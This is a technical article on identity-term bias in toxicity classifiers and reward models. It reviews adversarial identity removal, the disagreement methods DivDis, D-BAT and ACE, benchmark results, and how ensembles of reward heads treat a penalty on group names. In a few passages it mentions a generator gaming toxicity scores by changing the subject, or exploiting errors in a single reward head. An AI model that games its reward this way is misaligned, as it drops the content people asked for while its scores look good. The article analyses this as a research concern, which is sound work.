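| European Americans | 37.4% | 20.8% | 1.8% | 83.6 | 87.4 | 83.3 |
| African Americans | 44.7% | 24.8% | 1.8% | 83.4 | 89.0 | 78.2 |
| Asian Americans | 37.5% | 20.9% | 3.4% | 81.4 | 87.9 | 78.7 |
| Latino Americans | 43.0% | 28.0% | 2.0% | 81.1 | 90.1 | 74.2 |
| Religions | 45.3% | 30.4% | 2.0% | 71.2 | 77.3 | 95.1 |

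The scores fell steeply for every group, and the gap between women and men shrank from 9 percentage points to 0.2. Asian Americans went from one of the lowest rates to the highest, though the difference is less than two points. Religion is the exception on perplexity, which rose by a third. (GPT-2's figures for religion and for women are identical to two decimal places, so one of them may be a copying error, and the true rise could be different.)

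### What automatic scores leave out

These numbers don't measure whether the trained generator still writes about the groups. One published example continues "Two Asian girls are talking about" with a film, its studio and its makers. The text is harmless, but it doesn't mention the girls again. A generator that changed the subject whenever a prompt named a group would get excellent toxicity scores. Faal and colleagues did not count mentions of the groups or ask people to read the text.

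The perplexities in the table measure how predictable the generator's own output is, whereas Xu and colleagues measured how well a detoxified model predicts tweets that people wrote about minorities. Lower perplexity means more predictable text, so the drop from 81.1 to 74.2 for Latino Americans could reflect better or blander writing.

Perspective, the toxicity scorer used for evaluation, is also closely related to the reward model. Both come from Jigsaw's work on online comments, and if both penalize group names, avoiding the names improves both scores. Faal and colleagues attribute GPT-2's higher toxicity on BOLD than on the non-toxic web prompts to the generator's bias against identities, but some of the difference may come from Perspective reacting to the names in the continuations.

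Most importantly, they compared only the classifiers and did not train a second generator with an ordinary toxicity reward. The six-head version had 89% precision (the share of its flags that were right) and caught 90% of toxic comments, compared with 83% and 71% for a single-task version. This large gain in accuracy may well explain the lower toxicity, but the comparison doesn't show whether the identity heads reduced the penalty on group names. Testing that would require training two generators that differ only in the reward model, then counting how often their harmless answers name a group.

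### Removing identity information

The opposite approach is to train the shared layers so that nobody can read the identity from them. Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024), in *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*, compared it directly with identity heads, because one number switches between the two. Write $\theta$ for the weights of the shared layers and $\eta$ for the size of each training step. The layers change according to

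$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\big(J_{\text{tox}}-\lambda J_{\text{id}}\big).$$

If $\lambda$ is negative, the shared layers learn to improve the identity head's predictions, as in the 2019 network. If $\lambda$ is positive, the shared layers learn to worsen those predictions while the identity head still learns to improve them, an arrangement called adversarial training.

Schäfer and colleagues trained BERT on 100,000 comments from CivilComments, with identity heads at three levels. One predicts whether a text mentions any identity, another the class of identity (such as religion), and a third which of 24 identities it mentions. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. For the last column, they removed all comments about religion from the training data and tested on comments about religion.

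| Shared layers trained to | Toxicity | Specific identities | Toxicity, unseen religions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict toxicity only | 64 | 7 | 57 |
| Also predict all three levels | 64 | 38 | – |
| Hide the specific identity | 63 | 5 | 59 |
| Predict any mention, hide class and specific identity | 64 | 8 | 58 |
| Predict toxicity from text with identity-related words masked | 55 | 3 | 53 |

The network with three helpful identity heads got much better at recognizing identities but no better at detecting toxicity. Hiding the specific identity raised the score on unseen religions by two points, but Schäfer and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so a gain of that size could be chance. On data sets from other sources, the adversarial versions did about as well as the ordinary one. F1 can also stay constant while false positives fall and misses rise, so the table doesn't show whether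 either method weakens the shortcut. Individual cases suggest that removing identity information sometimes weakens it. The ordinary classifier wrongly flagged "And I bet Donnie has a black friend, too", and the version in the fourth row did not.

Removing all identity information from the shared layers would hurt the classifier, because 61% of toxic texts in this collection mention an identity, compared with 40% of other texts. If the shared layers contained no information about whether a text names a group, the classifier would have to flag the same share of texts with and without a name, which is demographic parity. In the invented filter's data, 20% of the texts with the name are harmful, compared with 9.1% of the others. A classifier that labeled every text without the name correctly would then flag 9.1% of the 1,250 texts with it, or 114, and miss at least 136 of the 250 harmful ones.

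Schäfer and colleagues avoid this by hiding only which group is mentioned, so the network can still detect that some group is. When they hid the mention itself, the classifier trained without religion lost seven points on the kinds of text it had been trained on. But a network that can detect mentions can still treat any mention as a sign of toxicity, like Garg and colleagues' "blind" classifier.

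### Four rules that fit the same data

Disagreeing heads are meant for complete correlation, where a misleading cue matches every training label. Suppose that every toxic training text names a group and expresses hostility, and that every benign one does neither. The training data then contain only two of the four possible combinations of group name and hostility. The table shows how four simple rules classify a text of each combination.

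| Text | Training label | Flag the name | Flag hostility | Flag either | Flag only both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Gay people are disgusting" | Toxic | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| "The gay choir sings on Friday" | None | Flag | Pass | Flag | Pass |
| "You are all idiots" | None | Pass | Flag | Flag | Pass |
| "The choir sings on Friday" | Benign | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

All four rules classify the training data perfectly. Ordinary training learns one of them, while the disagreement methods search for several at once, using unlabelled texts that include the combinations missing from the training data.

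In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee and colleagues call their method DivDis. For heads $f_1,f_2,\dots$ on one network, it minimizes

$$\sum_i \mathcal L_{\text{fit}}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j}I(f_i,f_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

The first sum makes every head fit the labelled texts. In the second, $I$ is the mutual information between two heads' decisions on the unlabelled texts, which is zero if the decisions are independent. The last sum keeps the share of texts each head flags near an expected share $p(y)$, so that no head fits the labelled texts but flags everything else.

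In a set of 400 unlabelled texts, with 100 for each combination of name or no name and hostile or not hostile, two heads that both flag the name have a mutual information of ln 2, or 0.69. If one head flags texts with either feature and the other flags only texts with both, the value is 0.085. If one flags the name and the other flags hostility, it is zero, so the loss favors the two rules we would like to tell apart. Lee and colleagues chose independence over disagreement because a head that always gives the opposite answer to another relies on the same cue.

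Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, do ask for plain disagreement. Their method, D-BAT, uses separate networks and trains them one after the other, because training them together was unstable. The first network learns in the ordinary way. The second fits the same labels and also minimizes

$$-\ln\big[p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)p_2\big]$$

on the unlabelled texts, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two networks' probabilities that a text is toxic. The expression in brackets is the chance that they disagree. If the first network flags the name and the unlabelled texts are all of the two missing kinds, the second must pass the choir and flag the insult, so it learns to flag hostility. Pagliardini and colleagues prove a general version of this for two equally predictive cues.

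D-BAT can fail in two ways. First, if one network has learned to flag texts that contain either an identity term or hostility, the network that disagrees with it on every unlabelled text flags only texts that contain both, so neither network judges hostility alone. Second, if the unlabelled texts also include the kinds seen in training, D-BAT pushes the networks to disagree on texts where the labels require them to agree.

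The newest of the three methods is ACE, from Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. It asks for disagreement only on the texts where the heads already disagree most. For two heads, the extra loss is

$$\frac1k\sum_{x\in T_{01}}\big[-\ln(1-p_1(x))-\ln p_2(x)\big]+\frac1k\sum_{x\in T_{10}}\big[-\ln p_1(x)-\ln(1-p_2(x))\big].$$

Here $T_{01}$ contains the $k$ unlabelled texts that head 1 is most likely to pass and head 2 to flag, and $T_{10}$ contains the $k$ texts for which the reverse is most likely. The operator sets $k$ by guessing a minimum for the mix rate, the share of unlabelled texts on which the two rules differ. In the example the mix rate is 50%. A guess of 10% gives $k=20$ in each direction, and the pair "flag the name" and "flag hostility" then has zero loss.

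The pair "flag either" and "flag only both" can't reach zero loss, because "flag only both" never flags a text that "flag either" passes. But for unbalanced data, Daniels and colleagues use a variant that takes the strongest disagreements in either direction, and it would accept this pair too.

### Choosing a head with a few labels

It isn't possible to tell which head is right from the heads alone, so Lee and colleagues have a person label the unlabelled texts on which the heads differ most, and keep the head that agrees with the labels most often. In the example, one label is enough, because marking "The gay choir sings on Friday" as benign rules out the head that flags the name.

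Choosing the texts this way matters when disagreements are rare. If the heads differ on 5% of texts, a random sample of 16 has a 44% chance of containing none of those texts, and its labels then can't distinguish the heads. Lee and colleagues used labels for 16 chosen texts in most experiments. With so few labels, one prejudiced or careless annotator can change which head is selected, so several people should label each text.

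The right choice of head also depends on the policy. A toxicity policy calls for the head that flags hostility. A hate speech policy forbids hostility only toward protected groups, so neither head is enough alone. The operator can instead require both heads to flag a text, using the head that learned the shortcut to detect group names.

### Results against other training methods

Several other methods also try to stop a model from relying on a misleading cue. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example and trains the model on whichever group currently has the highest loss. JTT ("just train twice") needs no group labels for training. It trains a model, finds the examples that the model gets wrong, and trains again with more weight on those. Last-layer retraining keeps the network's internal features and refits only the final layer on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples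 from each group.

Lee and colleagues compared these with DivDis on data in which the misleading cue predicts every training label. In the Waterbirds training photos, waterbirds always appear against water and landbirds against land. In MultiNLI, a text task, the model decides how one sentence relates to another, and in the altered training data, words such as "never" and "nobody" appear only when the sentences contradict each other. The table shows worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst.

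| Method | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.0% | 22.8% |
| JTT | 26.5% | 40.5% |
| Group DRO | 47.1% | 39.8% |
| DivDis | 82.4% | 71.5% |

JTT and Group DRO are unlikely to do well here because both give more weight to exceptions, and these training data contain none. DivDis also used unlabelled examples that broke the pattern, which the other methods did not. Last-layer retraining is a somewhat fairer comparison because it can use the same few labels. On Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, DivDis with 4 labels outperformed last-layer retraining with 128.

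When the training data do contain exceptions, the advantage shrinks or disappears. In the worst group, JTT reached 86.7% accuracy and DivDis 85.6% on the original Waterbirds data, while on the original CelebA data JTT reached 81.1% and DivDis 55.0%. For these results, the researchers used group labels to choose JTT's settings. When they instead tuned every method by average accuracy, DivDis did better than JTT, with 81.0% against 62.5% on Waterbirds and 55.0% against 40.6% on CelebA.

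Daniels and colleagues also tested the methods on the original Waterbirds data, choosing settings without target labels. Accuracy on the worst group was 70.9% for ACE, 67.7% for DivDis, 51.1% for ordinary training and 33.1% for D-BAT. ACE reached 70.9% only with a guessed mix rate of 50%, and a guess of 10% gave 53.9%. They used the test labels to identify the heads, so an operator with fewer labels could do worse.

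Another version of this test trained one head on the kind of bird and the other on the background. Worst-group accuracy rose to 50.3% for D-BAT and 75.6% for ACE, though ACE's result had a wide margin of error. DivDis stayed about the same. The equivalent for toxicity would be to train one head on toxicity labels and an identity head on whether the text names a group, with a penalty when the two make the same decisions. This would require identity labels, which CivilComments has for some of its comments.

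None of the disagreement experiments described here used CivilComments or any other toxicity data. MultiNLI is the closest substitute because its misleading cue is also a single word. On CivilComments, a disagreement method would have to beat the 69.2% worst-group accuracy that *WILDS* reports for simply giving toxic comments more weight, and also lower the false positive rates for individual groups.

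### Sensitivity to the unlabelled data

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023), Benoit, Jiang and colleagues tested how much DivDis and D-BAT depend on the choice of unlabelled data. They used the second section's pictures of digits joined to vehicles, and varied how often the digit and the vehicle matched in the unlabelled set. DivDis worked best when they matched half the time, and D-BAT when they never matched. At other match rates, accuracy dropped by up to 30 percentage points.

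The same split appears in the example with four kinds of text. If the unlabelled set has only the two missing kinds, "flag the name" and "flag hostility" disagree on every text. This is ideal for D-BAT, but DivDis pushes the network away from the right pair because each head's decision determines the other's, which makes their mutual information as high as possible. Daniels and colleagues found similar sensitivity on six image and text data sets. When the guessed mix rate was 10%, ACE beat the other methods at a true rate of 10%, but its accuracy fell as the true rate rose. With a guess of 50%, it was the best method at true rates of 50% or more and did poorly at lower ones.

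The choice of network also matters. Benoit and colleagues found that replacing the best pretrained model with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points, and that the best model differed between data sets. In one D-BAT experiment, a simple network reached 89% and a standard image network 57%. With the same training data but different unlabelled data, the simple network fell to 55% and the standard one rose to 77%.

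Adding heads did not help. On Waterbirds, D-BAT stayed at 57.1% with two to five networks, and DivDis stayed around 50%. A theoretical result helps explain why. On 16 unlabelled texts, 31 heads could each disagree with every other head on at least half of the texts without any of them being right on more than half. Disagreement alone therefore does not ensure that any head is accurate. It works when the network already tends to learn meaningful rules, such as judging hostility, and the penalty only has to push it from one of these rules to another.

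Benoit and colleagues also assume that someone always picks the best head, so performance could be lower in practice. They experimented mainly on images but expect their conclusions to hold more widely.

Pagliardini and colleagues warn of another risk when the unlabelled text comes from a different source than the training data. If the two are easy to tell apart, the second network can agree with the first on one source and disagree on the other without learning any new cue. Suppose a developer with labelled news comments wants to filter chatbot answers and uses those answers as the unlabelled data. The second head could satisfy the disagreement penalty by recognizing chatbot prose, without learning anything more about hostility.

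### Does the method suit real toxicity data?

The disagreement methods assume that the misleading rule fits the training labels. In real comment collections, the correlation between identity terms and labels is usually incomplete, so training would correct a head that relied only on identity terms. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their heads won't differ usefully if only one rule achieves a low training loss.

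A weaker form of the shortcut survives, because a slightly wrong rule can still have a low loss. In the invented collection, "flag hostility" makes no errors, and "flag hostility or the name" makes 450 errors in 100,000 comments. Both rules fit well enough for two heads to learn them, but the rules give different results only on those 450 comments.

DivDis would do little to separate such a pair. The two rules have a mutual information of 0.31 on an ordinary stream of comments, almost as much as two identical heads (0.33), so DivDis would push the heads toward some larger difference, perhaps in topic or length. ACE also has trouble separating them. Daniels and colleagues used 64 unlabelled texts per training step in their experiments on language tasks. Three quarters of such batches would contain no harmless mention of the group, but a guessed mix rate of 10% would still require the heads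 to disagree on about six texts.

An operator could fix this by collecting texts that contain the group's name, which would require a list of names but no labels. In the invented collection, 60% of those texts are harmless, so the two rules would differ on most of them. ACE can also require disagreement in one direction only, which fits the case where one head flags harmless mentions and the other passes them. Daniels and colleagues used it this way to detect faked measurements, where a fake can make a bad outcome look good but not the reverse. ACE did better on this task than DivDis and two simple baselines, but worse than a method that used extra information about the measurements.

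An operator who has collected harmless mentions could label them instead of training diversified heads. A few thousand labelled examples could be added to the training data, as Dixon and colleagues did with Wikipedia passages, or used for JTT or last-layer retraining. Disagreeing heads make more sense when labels are scarce and the correlation is nearly complete, as with rare group names, new slang and reclaimed slurs, for which a collection may contain almost no harmless uses. Annotators would then need to know how the group's members use the word.

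### Several heads in a reward model

A reward model can have several heads too. Daniels and colleagues cite earlier work that combined scores from an ensemble of reward models to keep generators from exploiting errors in any one model. The effect on an identity-term penalty depends on how the developer combines the scores.

Suppose two heads give the same rewards except that one subtracts 0.4 from answers that name a group. As in the section on rewards, 30% of the starting model's answers name the group, and $\beta=0.1$.

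| Reward used in training | Penalty on the name | Share of answers that name the group, at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased head only | 0 | 30% |
| Average of both heads | 0.2 | 5.5% |
| Lower of the two scores | 0.4 | 0.8% |

Taking the lower score is a natural precaution against a generator that exploits one head's errors, since an answer then has to score well on both. But it also applies in full any penalty that a single head has learned. Averaging ten heads, one of which has the penalty, would leave 22%. Averaging helps only if the other nine lack the penalty, and heads trained on the same comparisons will probably share it.

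A developer could instead train the heads to predict the annotators' choices in the existing comparisons but disagree on new pairs of answers. The developer would then choose among the heads by labeling pairs in which the better answer names a group and the worse one doesn't. This would take more than one label, because judging quality is harder than judging whether a sentence about a choir is hostile. If the existing comparisons already include many such pairs, a head that always penalizes naming a group will fit them badly, and the developer may do just as well by giving those pairs more weight.
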